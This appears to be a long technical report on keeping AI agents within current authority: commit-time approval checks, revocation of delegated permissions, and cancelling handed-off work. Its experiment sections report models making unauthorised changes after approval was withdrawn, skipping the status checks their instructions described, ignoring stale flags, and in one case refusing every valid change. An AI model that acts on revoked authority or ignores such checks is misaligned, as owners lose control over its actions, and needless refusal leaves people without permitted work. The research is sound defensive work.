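| Requirement | Evidence found | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a live approval? | Approval 3 | Yes |
| Does the approved version match the ticket? | The version recorded with approval 4 | Yes, both are version 8 |

The program allows the refund, although nobody who has seen version 8 currently approves it. Approval 3 has not been revoked but is for a different version, while approval 4 is for version 8 but has been revoked. The program combines approval 3's unrevoked status with approval 4's version, as if both belonged to a single valid approval.

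Commit-time authorisation requires a single justification *J* in which every part *p* is current. The faulty program checks only that each *p* is current in some *J*, so it can accept parts that are current in different justifications. To enforce the stricter condition, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the checker rejects any combination of evidence from more than one justification.

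A stale approval doesn't block a valid one. If approval 4 were still valid, the checker would reject the mixture but accept approval 4 with its own evidence, so the agent could proceed even though it also held the stale approval 3.

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, applies the rule as follows:

1. The agent proposes an exact change and names the justifications it holds.
2. CommitGate takes them in order. It checks that each has all the required parts, that the right issuer signed them, that they are still current and that they cover the proposed change.
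3. If none passes, CommitGate refuses and reports whether evidence was missing or was present but invalid.
4. If one passes, CommitGate forwards the request to the service that makes the change.
5. The service checks again in the same atomic step as the change.

CommitGate's approval is only provisional because its own check can also go stale. The fifth step closes this gap. A service that performs the whole check itself doesn't need CommitGate for safety, but CommitGate can still reject bad requests earlier and return a better explanation.

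### When another service holds the approval

The final check is simplest when one database holds both the approvals and the data the agent will change, because a single transaction can cover both. Often, though, they are stored in different systems. A ticket service, for example, can lock its own records during a write, but it can't stop someone from withdrawing an approval in a separate service at the same time.

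CommitGate uses a reservation to handle approvals withdrawn just before the agent acts. The approval service checks the justification and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for that exact change to that version of the ticket. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same atomic step as the write.

The reservation brings back a short window in which the agent can act on a revoked approval. In one scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, expiring at tick 12. The owner revoked the underlying approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation until the end of tick 12. If a reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the change can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. Ending the permission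 immediately would require reservations that the approval service can revoke, or a joint commit by both services.

### What five models did when authority changed

With commit-time authorisation, the service checks the approval when it commits the change. Santos-Grueiro also tested how well agents hold back when an approval is no longer valid and the service doesn't check. Five models worked on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held.

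After the agent's first preparation or write step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something else the agent's authority depended on. Some agents received no signal of this, some received a factual notice with the result of the preparation step, and some had a status tool they could query at any time. Under each arrangement, each model had 36 runs in which the owner made a withdrawal or change. The table shows how many of these runs ended with the agent completing the task by making an unauthorised change.

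| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which it queried the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Many of the unauthorised changes in the first column were unavoidable. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner changed the approval or the path, and the agent couldn't detect this with its ordinary tools. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. Qwen still made an unauthorised change in 11 of those 14 runs, Gemma in 13, GPT in 8 and Sonnet in 9. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 runs that its provider allowed. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, also found that models often keep to their original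 plan and repeat similar tool calls without first checking what has changed.

The notice made a large difference. After receiving it, GPT, Fable and Sonnet together completed only one task without authority. Qwen completed 15, but in 12 of them it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. Better attention to notices wouldn't fix those 12 cases, because the weakness is in how the agent batches its work.

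GPT and Sonnet behaved almost identically when told about a change, but GPT did much better when they had to check for one themselves. With the status tool, GPT's unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, while Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. The 95% confidence intervals for unauthorised completions with the tool, 2% to 18% for GPT and 45% to 75% for Sonnet, don't overlap. GPT queried the tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Sonnet in 12, and each model avoided any unauthorised change in the same number of runs. The published totals don't show whether these were the same runs, but the match suggests that both models nearly always followed the rule when they checked.

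An owner who has seen an agent stop when told to therefore can't assume that it will check whether its approval still stands. The software around the model could instead look up the approval's status before each consequential step and show the model the result, so that the model is notified of every change without having to check.

Some models may carry on even after a check reports a problem. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected operations after a verification tool had correctly reported that a required protection was missing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) concludes that displaying the state of a task helps only to the extent that the model acts on it. And an owner can always withdraw an approval between the agent's last check and its action.

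The study has only 18 synthetic tasks, and each model attempted each task once per condition. Anthropic's API refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under its "cyber" category. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, benign security work can also trigger this category. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's fractions describe a selected set of tasks and don't support a close comparison with the other models.

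### After a refusal

Each model also worked on the same tasks with a service that checked authority at the commit point. In 42 of each model's 108 runs with an owner change, the agent could still reach its goal legitimately, for instance by getting approval for the new version. GPT did so in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Anthropic's API refused Fable's other 13 runs, so Fable succeeded in every one of these runs it was allowed to finish. In the remaining 66 runs, the owner had withdrawn authority without offering a replacement, so the right response was to stop.

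In a test on real coding work, agents running on the OpenHands software fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested and published the result. A release service held separate approvals for production, which users see, and staging, which is for trials. The instructions named a command for checking an approval's status and told the agent to publish to staging if it lost approval for production.

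When the owner silently revoked the production approval and the service didn't check it, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When the service did check, it refused every attempt to publish under a revoked approval and accepted all 12 publications in the runs without a revocation. After a refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had queried the approval's status before first trying to publish, although the instructions told them how.

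Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs. Most of the others ended because the agent reached its request limit, often when nobody had revoked anything, so their failure to publish doesn't mean they noticed a revocation.

### Scores that ignore permission

In the unprotected OpenHands runs, the code passed all its tests even when the agent had no right to publish it. A developer who judged the agents by test results alone would have counted those runs as successes.

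Santos-Grueiro checked whether an established benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has the same blind spot. *τ-bench* tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline. A scoring program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn full marks for a return that the customer never confirmed.

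In three of the shop tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation), Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the customer could revoke. The customer revoked it just before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorised change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave full credit every time. Qwen, which rarely finished a task, earned credit for one. When the agents queried the permission and received a notice of the revocation, none made the change.

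These results concern the benchmark's scoring. They don't show that the agents disobeyed anyone, because the agents had no warning of the late revocations. The benchmark's database had no record of the added permission, so a scorer that checks only the final database can't distinguish an authorised address change from an unauthorised one. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation alongside task success, which requires a log of the permissions in force at each commit point.

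### Approved actions that run later

A person may approve an action long after the agent proposed it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until someone decides on it. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, an approved call runs unchanged when the agent resumes. The agent may resume hours or days later.

In 25 runs across five models, the owner was due to change a relevant fact around the time of approval. Two runs ended before the change. In the other 23, the agents had 28 writes waiting, and LangChain executed all of them even though their authority had lapsed. The model had no turn between the change and the execution of its call, so it had no chance to check whether the authority still held.

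Santos-Grueiro then added a check in LangChain and another in the ticket service, and together the checks refused all 28. After a refusal, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet always reread the ticket before doing anything else. They then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

An agent can also make its own approval stale. Each of the five models sent two writes together, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain without the protection carried out the second write anyway, while the protected version refused it. Whether that refusal was useful depends on the writes. An approver who saw both at once may well have meant to allow both, in which case the policy was stricter than she intended.

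These tests used LangChain 1.4.4, which matches a list of decisions to a list of waiting calls by order. Since version 1.4.6, developers can give each call its own pause and identifier, which reduces the risk of attaching a decision to the wrong call. LangChain recommends this option for new agents and plans to make it the default. The tool still runs once the decision arrives, so the facts may have changed since the agent proposed the call.

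Other products recheck particular facts. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the approval decision for the individual call and a fingerprint of its arguments, and Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file. Each check covers only one part of what justifies an action, and only on one route to that action.

### When a record says it is stale

In a simpler experiment, the model didn't have to decide whether to check validity. It saw the result of a validity check just before its final answer and had to either commit a change or abort it. It couldn't check anything further. Each of the 54 tasks ran once with valid authority and four times with something out of date.

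| Model | Changes committed despite a stale flag | Valid changes committed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

Qwen ignored the flags almost completely. It produced the requested result in 262 of 270 runs, though it had authority in only 55. The other models rejected many valid changes. GPT rejected all 54 valid changes on the grounds that the authority had to be checked again first, which the experiment didn't allow.

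GPT was probably cautious because its choices were restricted. In the service study, where it could read and query, it completed all 72 tasks in which nothing changed. An agent that can't verify a fact may have to choose between acting without checking and not acting at all, so a designer who adds a warning should also give the agent a way to check the fact. The option to commit was labelled "safe_commit", and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that this wording may have influenced the models.

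### Approval failures in released products

To see whether such failures occur outside experiments, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments or on a different machine, even though nothing had changed between approval and action. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it relied on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

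Vendors classed four of those five, and none of the other 12, under MITRE's *CWE-367*, the standard catalogue entry for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. Closing the time gap would therefore not have helped in most of the cases, which required a stricter match between what the person approved and what the software executed.

Only one of the 17 advisories closely resembles a withdrawn approval. In that case, a queued action ran after the operator had tightened the policy. In a separate example, Jenkins, a program for building and testing software, had a flaw that let users rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the 17 by rules that exclude many other kinds of flaw. The advisories show that approvals fail in released products, but not how often anyone is harmed because an agent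 acts seconds after a revocation.

### Why the protected services score zero

No unauthorised change went through on any of Santos-Grueiro's protected paths. As in the PORTICO tests, the same rule determined both what the service refused and what counted as a violation, so this result was certain in advance.

The partial defences are more informative because they could fail in different ways. Santos-Grueiro ran 300 requests in which one service held the approvals and another held the tickets. The ticket stayed the same, so only the approval could make a request invalid.

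| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the first check passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Service checks only the ticket's version | Change made | Change made |
| Agent's software checks both services, then writes | Change refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

Checking the version protects against a changed ticket but not a withdrawn approval. Rechecking both services catches an earlier withdrawal but misses one between the recheck and the write. In the last row, the withdrawal always came before the approval service issued the reservation. A later withdrawal would have fallen within the reservation's short exposure window.

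Ma, Li and colleagues scripted 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. A check against stored information stopped none of them, whereas a live check at execution stopped all of them. This result again follows largely from the design, but it provides some independent support because the researchers and software were different.

Santos-Grueiro also gives a machine-checked proof that every change made under the rule has a valid justification when it is made. The proof assumes that every change passes through the protected service and that the service checks and writes in one atomic step. If either assumption fails, an unauthorised change can get through.

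### What the check costs

On ordinary computers and cloud machines, CommitGate's first check took on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same evidence. The full sequence of checking, reserving and writing took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. The time for the full sequence matters more for a service that currently checks nothing, but both delays are short compared with the seconds a model takes to choose its action.

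The length of a reservation involves the same trade-off as any time-to-live. When 16 programs on two cloud machines worked on different tickets at once, about 97% of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and practically all within 300 milliseconds. On a desktop computer, no change finished within 10 milliseconds.

A longer reservation doesn't help when many agents want to change the same ticket. In bursts of 16 requests, one succeeded and 15 failed, because the first write changed the version the others relied on. Each of the 15 would have to read the ticket again and perhaps get a new approval. In a busy queue where people give the approvals, that could take far longer than the milliseconds spent checking.

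### Where a check at the commit point falls short

The service can enforce only what its policy mentions, so a check that works as designed can still let many attacks through. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on attacks that other researchers had written. It stopped all 1,200 of the one-off invalid changes that involved facts it tracked, but let through 25% of the full set of 2,560 attacks, because many exploited facts it didn't track. A reimplementation of another commit-time check, CommitGuard, let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro notes that this version used a different policy and a different service from CommitGate, so the figure doesn't measure CommitGate's performance.

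The protected service also cannot check changes that bypass it. If the refund agent holds a password for the shop's bank account, it can pay a customer without the payment service checking the agent's approval. Each such route needs its own check, or the agent must lose access to it.

A policy can also be too strict. In one part of the LangChain study, each approval covered the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still made the approval stale. This caused 16 needless refusals across the five models. Tying each approval only to the facts relevant to the agent's change can avoid this. In another test with nine harmless changes, the service accepted all nine when it tracked only relevant facts and none when it used one counter for everything. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and if they leave one out, the service can accept a change it should refuse.

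The check also depends on accurate records. When Santos-Grueiro made the component that looks up current facts return false information, CommitGate's first check passed every time. The shop's refund of 12 April would also have passed, even with a check made at the instant of payment, because the withdrawal had not yet reached the shop's records.

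## Delegated permissions: what must be remembered to apply a revocation

A check at the commit point needs accurate records. *Delegation*, in which one holder passes all or part of a permission to another, makes those records harder to keep. Even a correct list of current holders may not contain enough information to work out who should lose the permission after the next revocation.

### Same permissions, different answers

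Suppose a company lets a manager export customer data. The manager passes this permission to an agent, which schedules an export. Before the export runs, the company revokes the manager's permission. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, compare two histories in which the same revocation should have opposite results for the agent:

| Step | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company grants the manager the permission | The same |
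| 2 | The manager grants it to the agent | The same |
| 3 | The manager grants it to the agent again | The company grants it to the agent directly |
| 4 | The company revokes the manager's permission | The same |
| 5 | The agent's export should fail | The agent's export should succeed |

After step 3, the manager and the agent can both export data in either world, so the list of current permissions is identical. In World A, however, both of the agent's grants came from the manager, so neither is valid once the manager loses access. In World B, the company's own grant to the agent survives. A system that saved only the list of permissions after step 3 could not determine at step 5 whether the agent may still export data.

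### Grant graphs and cascades

A *grant graph* records who gave a permission to whom. Each person or agent is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The owner of the resource is the root and always has the permission. Anyone else has it if a path of arrows leads from the root to them. In Choi and colleagues' model, anyone who has the permission can also pass it on and take back their own grants.

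World A's graph is a single path from the company through the manager to the agent. World B has an extra arrow from the company straight to the agent. When the company revokes the manager's grant, the system removes the arrow from the company to the manager, and no path from the company to the agent remains in World A.

*Cascading revocation* deletes the arrow the company named and every arrow that starts from someone the root can no longer reach, including the manager's grant to the agent. Under a persistent rule, the system deletes only the named arrow, and the manager's grant stays on file without effect. The agent's export fails in World A under both rules, but the outcomes differ if the company later restores the manager's permission. The agent then regains its permission at once under the persistent rule, whereas after a cascade the manager would have to grant it again. The persistent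 rule suits a manager who was briefly suspended, but it could also restore permission to an agent that everyone has forgotten.

A cascade can easily remove too much. The simplest kind cuts off every agent downstream of the revoked grant, which would wrongly stop the agent in World B. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents to cut off as those that had a path from the root before the revocation and have none afterwards. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had several grantors. The simple cascade cut off the shared agent in all 320 test revocations that should have spared it. The researchers designed the workloads, so 13 in 25 is not an estimate of how common shared agents are in real use.

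A cascade can also remove too little. If it follows only the grants that one organisation can see, it misses agents elsewhere that depended on them, as it did in all 880 relevant cases that Liu and colleagues replayed. It can also miss an agent whose two grantors withdraw simultaneously. A program that considers each withdrawal separately finds that the other grant still supports the agent, so it leaves the agent's permissions in place. The program has to remove both grants before it looks for a remaining path to the agent.

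These mistakes occur in mature software too. The database PostgreSQL does not revoke a privilege that other privileges depend on unless the administrator asks for a cascade, which revokes the dependent privileges as well. According to the manual page *REVOKE*, a user may keep a privilege after a cascade if someone else also granted it. But Lane's *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held* reported that cascades had ignored those other grants in some cases since version 8.0. An earlier fix had a coding error and "never worked".

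### "Revoke" has several meanings

Whether the agent in World A should lose its permission at all depends on why the company is revoking the manager's. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices, which Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, summarise and criticise:

| Question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
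| What happens to people who received the permission from the holder? | They keep it (local) | They lose it too (global) |
| What happens to grants the holder has from other people? | They stand (weak) | They go too, if those people's own rights depend on the revoker (strong) |
| Can someone grant the permission again? | Yes (delete) | Not effectively, until someone lifts a ban (negative) |

The three questions have two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. Choi and colleagues' cascading rule corresponds to a weak, global deletion. It keeps grants from other people, removes onward grants that have lost their support, and lets the company grant the permission again.

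Cramer and Casini argue that an employee who moves to another position should lose the permission, but that the grants they made should stay. On that view, the company needs a local revocation, and the agent's export should go ahead even in World A. The system could do this by replacing the manager's grant to the agent with one from the company. If the manager had abused the permission, it would make sense to delete the onward grants as well, and a ban would stop a sympathetic colleague from restoring access. The instruction "revoke the manager's access" doesn't specify which case applies, so the company's policy has to specify it, or the software has to prompt for a choice.

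Cramer and Casini find two weaknesses in the classification. They consider a weak revocation that imposes a ban contradictory, because a weak revocation is supposed to leave other people's grants alone and a ban overrules them. They also show that the order of events can matter when it shouldn't. Suppose Ann has granted a permission to Bob and Carol, and Bob is about to grant it to Carol as well. If Ann makes a strong, global deletion of Bob's permission before he does so, Carol is unaffected. If Bob makes his grant first, the extra grant leaves Carol worse off, because Ann's deletion then removes all her access, including what Ann gave her.

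### When two histories can share a record

Keeping every event forever would be safe but wasteful. Choi and colleagues conclude that a system can store two histories as the same record, without ever giving a wrong answer later, only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is either valid after both or invalid after both. They call what such a record preserves the *residual authorisation state*.

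Let *ρ*(*h*) be the set of all future sequences that are valid after history *h*. Histories *h* and *h*′ can share a record if *ρ*(*h*) = *ρ*(*h*′). If the two sets differ, some sequence is valid after one history but not the other, and a system with the same record for both would misclassify that sequence in one case. A system that records which set applies can determine whether any future sequence is valid, so it needs nothing else. This reasoning comes from automata theory, where Myhill and Nerode used it in the 1950s to count the states a machine needs.

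Worlds A and B must have different records, because the sequence "the company revokes the manager's grant, then the agent exports" is valid only in World B. Other details can safely be dropped, such as a second identical grant from the manager, which changes nothing in this model.

### Forty-five hidden bits

Choi and colleagues prove that a list of permissions can leave out a great deal. The proof builds many histories that look alike now and then finds a future that separates any two of them. With ten agents, one owner and one right, it goes as follows:

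1. The owner grants the permission to agent 1, agent 1 grants it to agent 2, and so on up to agent 10. This chain gives everyone the permission.
2. Anyone in the chain may also make direct grants to agents further along, skipping those in between. These shortcuts don't change who has the permission. They don't even change who can reach whom, because the chain already connects each member to everyone after it.
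3. Agent 2 can receive one possible shortcut, from the owner. Agent 3 can receive two, from the owner and agent 1, and agent 10 can receive nine. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 possible shortcuts, and each may be present or absent independently of the rest.
4. To test whether agent 3 gave agent 7 a shortcut, let the owner and agents 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 each revoke any direct grant to agent 7. They all still have the permission, because the chain up to agent 6 is intact. Agent 7 then tries to use its permission. All arrows run forwards along the chain, so the only one that can still lead to agent 7 is the shortcut from agent 3. The attempt is valid exactly when that shortcut exists.
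5. The same kind of test works for every shortcut. If two histories differ in even one shortcut, some future sequence is valid after only one of them, so they need different records.

The 45 yes-or-no facts allow 2⁴⁵ combinations, so about 35 trillion different histories produce the same list of current permissions. For *N* agents and *r* independent rights, the number of these hidden facts is *rN*(*N* − 1)/2.

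Forty-five bits fit into six bytes, so they are easy to store. The danger is that a system may discard them because they don't affect what anyone can currently do. The figure describes an arrangement chosen to hide as much information as possible. A company whose agents seldom have more than one grantor would have far fewer hidden facts to lose.

### How the rules change what a system must remember

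The total amount of information a system needs depends on what the rules allow. For ten agents and one right, Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following, leaving aside one extra state that marks a history as invalid:

| Rules | Information needed | Growth with the number of agents *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revoke | 10 bits | *N* |
| Revocation, any number of grantors per agent | 100 bits | *N*² |
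| Revocation, at most one grantor per agent | 32 bits | *N* log *N* |

Without revocation, one bit per agent is enough to record whether it has the permission. With revocation and no limit on grantors, the system must in effect store, for each of the ten agents, which of ten possible grantors currently grant it the permission. Cascading revocation reduces this storage by almost nothing in the worst case. If the rules allow at most *Δ* grantors per agent, the storage needed for *N* agents grows in proportion to *NΔ* log(*eN*/*Δ*), where *e* is about 2.718.

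Capping the number of grantors per agent saves memory by forbidding backup grants. With a cap of one, World B couldn't exist, and the agent would lose its permission when the manager did, even though the company also wanted it to have access. The company would have to notice and grant the permission again. For ten agents, saving 68 bits isn't worth that, though a company might still choose a cap because single chains are easier for people to follow.

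Choi and colleagues also calculate how often a system must err if it retains only part of the information. Suppose each of *m* shortcuts is equally likely to be present or absent, and someone asks about a random one after the system has made its summary. If the summary retains *b* bits of information about the shortcuts, the error rate is at least *h*⁻¹(1 − *b*/*m*). Here *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, and *h*⁻¹ converts that uncertainty back to an error rate between 0 and one half. The system errs half the time if its summary retains none of the 45 bits, and at least 11% of the time if it retains half of them. Longer reasoning over the same summary can't reduce this minimum, so to do better the system has to go back to the history or the ledger, the full record of grants.

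### What a summary lost

To test language models, Choi and colleagues generated pairs of synthetic episodes modelled on the two worlds. In the main set, both episodes of a pair have the same current permissions, later revocation and final request, but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both episodes correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero and one that guesses at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

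GPT-5.6 answered both episodes correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it received the full history, but in none when it received an extract of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In every pair, the extract was identical for both episodes, so it lacked the deciding fact and no reader could have done better than chance. GPT-5.6 performed at chance, with 32 of 64 individual answers correct.

The zero therefore measures the extract, not GPT-5.6's reasoning. A fixed program made the extracts, so the result also doesn't show how often a model-written summary would lose the same facts. It does show that a summary can describe current permissions well enough but lack the facts needed to apply a revocation.

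Four open models each attempted 16 pairs with an extract, and got 0, 0, 0 and 2 right. When they could also look up the current decision in a trusted ledger, they got 16, 16, 16 and 15 right. With a dummy lookup, which returned plausible answers unrelated to the ledger, all four got none right. Because the real lookup supplied the decision itself, the experiment tested only whether the models would use it.

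Agents also have to consult the ledger when a lookup is available. In another test with the lookup, Qwen3.6 got all 32 pairs right with its reasoning mode off, but only 12 with it on. With reasoning on, it consulted the ledger in 24 of 64 episodes, answered all of those correctly, and relied on the extract for the rest. A later version of the test added a separate step for deciding whether to consult the ledger. With reasoning on, Qwen then did so in 58 episodes and got 29 pairs right. The design of the first test may therefore explain much of the poor result, but software can avoid relying on the model to check by supplying the ledger's decision every time.

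### Lost information and poor use of it

A long-running agent often has to maintain its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on 96 new pairs each. The models read 64 events in batches of eight and, after each batch, rewrote a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. For each rewrite, they had only the previous memory and the new events, not the final question. Before that question, some of the agent's backup grants had ended through direct revocation, a cascade or expiry.

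For comparison, the same models answered from the full history and from an exact ledger. A separate program replayed each saved memory under four possible revocations to check whether it supported the right answers. The table shows how many of 32 pairs succeeded.

| Model and how backup grants ended | Answers from own memory | Answers from full history | Answers from exact ledger | Memories that passed the replay |
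|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, revocation | 24 | 29 | 32 | 15 |
| Qwen, cascade | 19 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Qwen, expiry | 14 | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma, revocation | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma, cascade | 18 | 28 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemma, expiry | 15 | 31 | 29 | 30 |

Overall, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its own memory and 94 from the ledger. Gemma answered 61 correctly from memory and 88 from the ledger. The memory limit didn't cause the lower scores from memory, because the largest exact ledger took only 833 tokens.

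Qwen and Gemma failed on expiry in different ways. Qwen's main problem was that its notes no longer contained what it needed. Only 13 pairs of its memories passed the replay, and it answered all 13 correctly. Gemma's notes passed for 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those correctly. Its notes still listed expired grants with the correct deadlines, which the replay program applied properly. Gemma may have treated some of those grants as live, but the test can't show why it answered incorrectly.

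Gemma's score of zero after cascades is misleading. Its memories often kept a grant but omitted the earlier grant it depended on, so the program rejected the whole memory. When the program instead skipped the records it couldn't use, the remaining records gave correct answers for 31 of the 32 pairs.

If the notes have lost a grant, the system needs a ledger outside the model. If the notes are adequate but the model misreads them, a program should apply the rules. An agent given only a larger memory could still fail as Gemma did.

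Searching old events can't safely replace a ledger either. In a separate test, Qwen received up to 1,024 tokens of history chosen by a simple keyword method. It allowed every request and got none of 128 pairs right. When given the most recent events instead, it got 52 right. Keyword matching can find a grant but miss the later revocation that ended it, although better search methods might find both more often.

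Both memory tests used generated events with a few fixed patterns of grants and only one or two models, so the scores don't predict how often agents in real companies would fail. The comparison also slightly favours the ledger, because the model was told in the ledger prompt that the record was complete but warned in the memory prompt that something might be missing.

### A gate still needs the grants

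Finally, Choi and colleagues tested whether the model's wrong decisions would take effect. Qwen worked from extracts in two separate runs of 128 episodes and attempted eight unauthorised actions in each. In the first run, the software carried out every action Qwen proposed, including the eight unauthorised ones. In the second, a *hard gate* checked each proposal against the trusted ledger before execution and blocked all eight.

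The gate was bound to succeed because it had the correct answer to every request. It didn't improve Qwen's judgement, and the model got no pair right in either run. A gate also can't help when the model wrongly refuses a permitted request, because there is no action to let through. It still needs the 45 bits. If the company's ledger records only who currently has access, the gate will have to guess, as the model did.

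A system can store the record of grants with the permission instead of in a central ledger. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates a permission adds a signed link to a chain of tokens. The service that receives a request checks every link back to the root for revocation, without relying on earlier checks. In World A, the check would fail at the manager's link. In World B, the agent could present a second token that came directly from the company. This design works well when revoking a permission should also revoke everything delegated from it, but if the manager had only changed jobs, someone would have to issue the agent a new token. The check also doesn't call back work that the agent passed to another system before the revocation, a gap in cascading that *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out.

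## Ending a task that has already started other work

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang show how work an agent has already handed off can still take effect when the agent appears to have stopped.

In their example, applied to the online shop, the owner lets a purchasing agent restock lamps. The agent reserves 500 lamps with a supplier and leaves a message in a queue for an ordering program, which will later turn the reservation into an order. The owner then cancels the task. She gets a receipt for the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and when the ordering program reads it, the shop buys 500 lamps.

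Shutting down the ordering program would prevent this, but it might also stop legitimate orders for the warehouse manager, whose permission nobody has withdrawn.

### What can carry a permission onward

Zhu and Wang use the term *carrier* for anything that can preserve, pass on or use a permission after the agent has gone. Carriers include:

- subtasks and child processes
- queued messages and automatic retries
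- scheduled jobs and timers
- callbacks, which let an outside service set off further work later
- credentials derived from the original one
- reservations, and operations that a service has prepared but not completed

Many of these exist only as stored records until something activates them, so a list of running programs won't show them. The usual signs that a task has stopped each cover only part of the list:

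| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | The other system received the request, and may have tried to act on it | Whether the work, its subtasks and its messages have stopped |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote tasks, credentials, scheduled jobs and queued messages |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |
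| Revocation of a delegated grant | Certain agents have lost the permission | Work those agents started earlier |
| One service reports nothing outstanding | That service's part is finished | Other services, and messages in transit |

The shop's owner had the first three signs, and together they still didn't cover the queue.

### What MCP and A2A promise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two standards that govern much of the work agents hand off, connects agents to tools. Its Tasks extension lets a tool reply at once with a task number and finish the work later. Under MCP's *Tasks*, a request to cancel only signals intent. The server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still show as "working" and may end as "completed". The agent's software may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request.

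Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that in the November 2025 version of MCP Tasks, the server answered a cancellation with the task's state. Since July 2026 it has sent only an acknowledgement. The new version also dropped the command for listing tasks, so software that has deleted a task's ID has no standard way to find out whether the work stopped.

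The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets an agent cancel a single request that never became a task. MCP's Ruby SDK doesn't forcibly stop a tool's code. The tool has to check for cancellation itself, and if it finishes after the cancellation, the server withholds the result. A payment could therefore go through without the agent receiving confirmation.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another, often at a different company. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that the server attempts to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees a description of the agent, a task number and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. The caller therefore can't tell from a "canceled" status what happened to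 a reservation that the other agent made along the way. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the command, says only that callers should expect no more updates about the task.

Zhu and Wang think a protocol should not guarantee cancellation, because remote work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it. A supplier or bank often couldn't honor such a guarantee. It is dangerous to treat the receipt for a cancellation request as proof that the work has stopped.

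### Stop controls that don't stop

MCP and A2A warn that a cancellation may fail, but agent frameworks often make it seem that a stopped run has really stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that used no language model and logged exactly when each tool's action took effect.

| Framework | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after the deadline | Action took effect while the run waited for approval |
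|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
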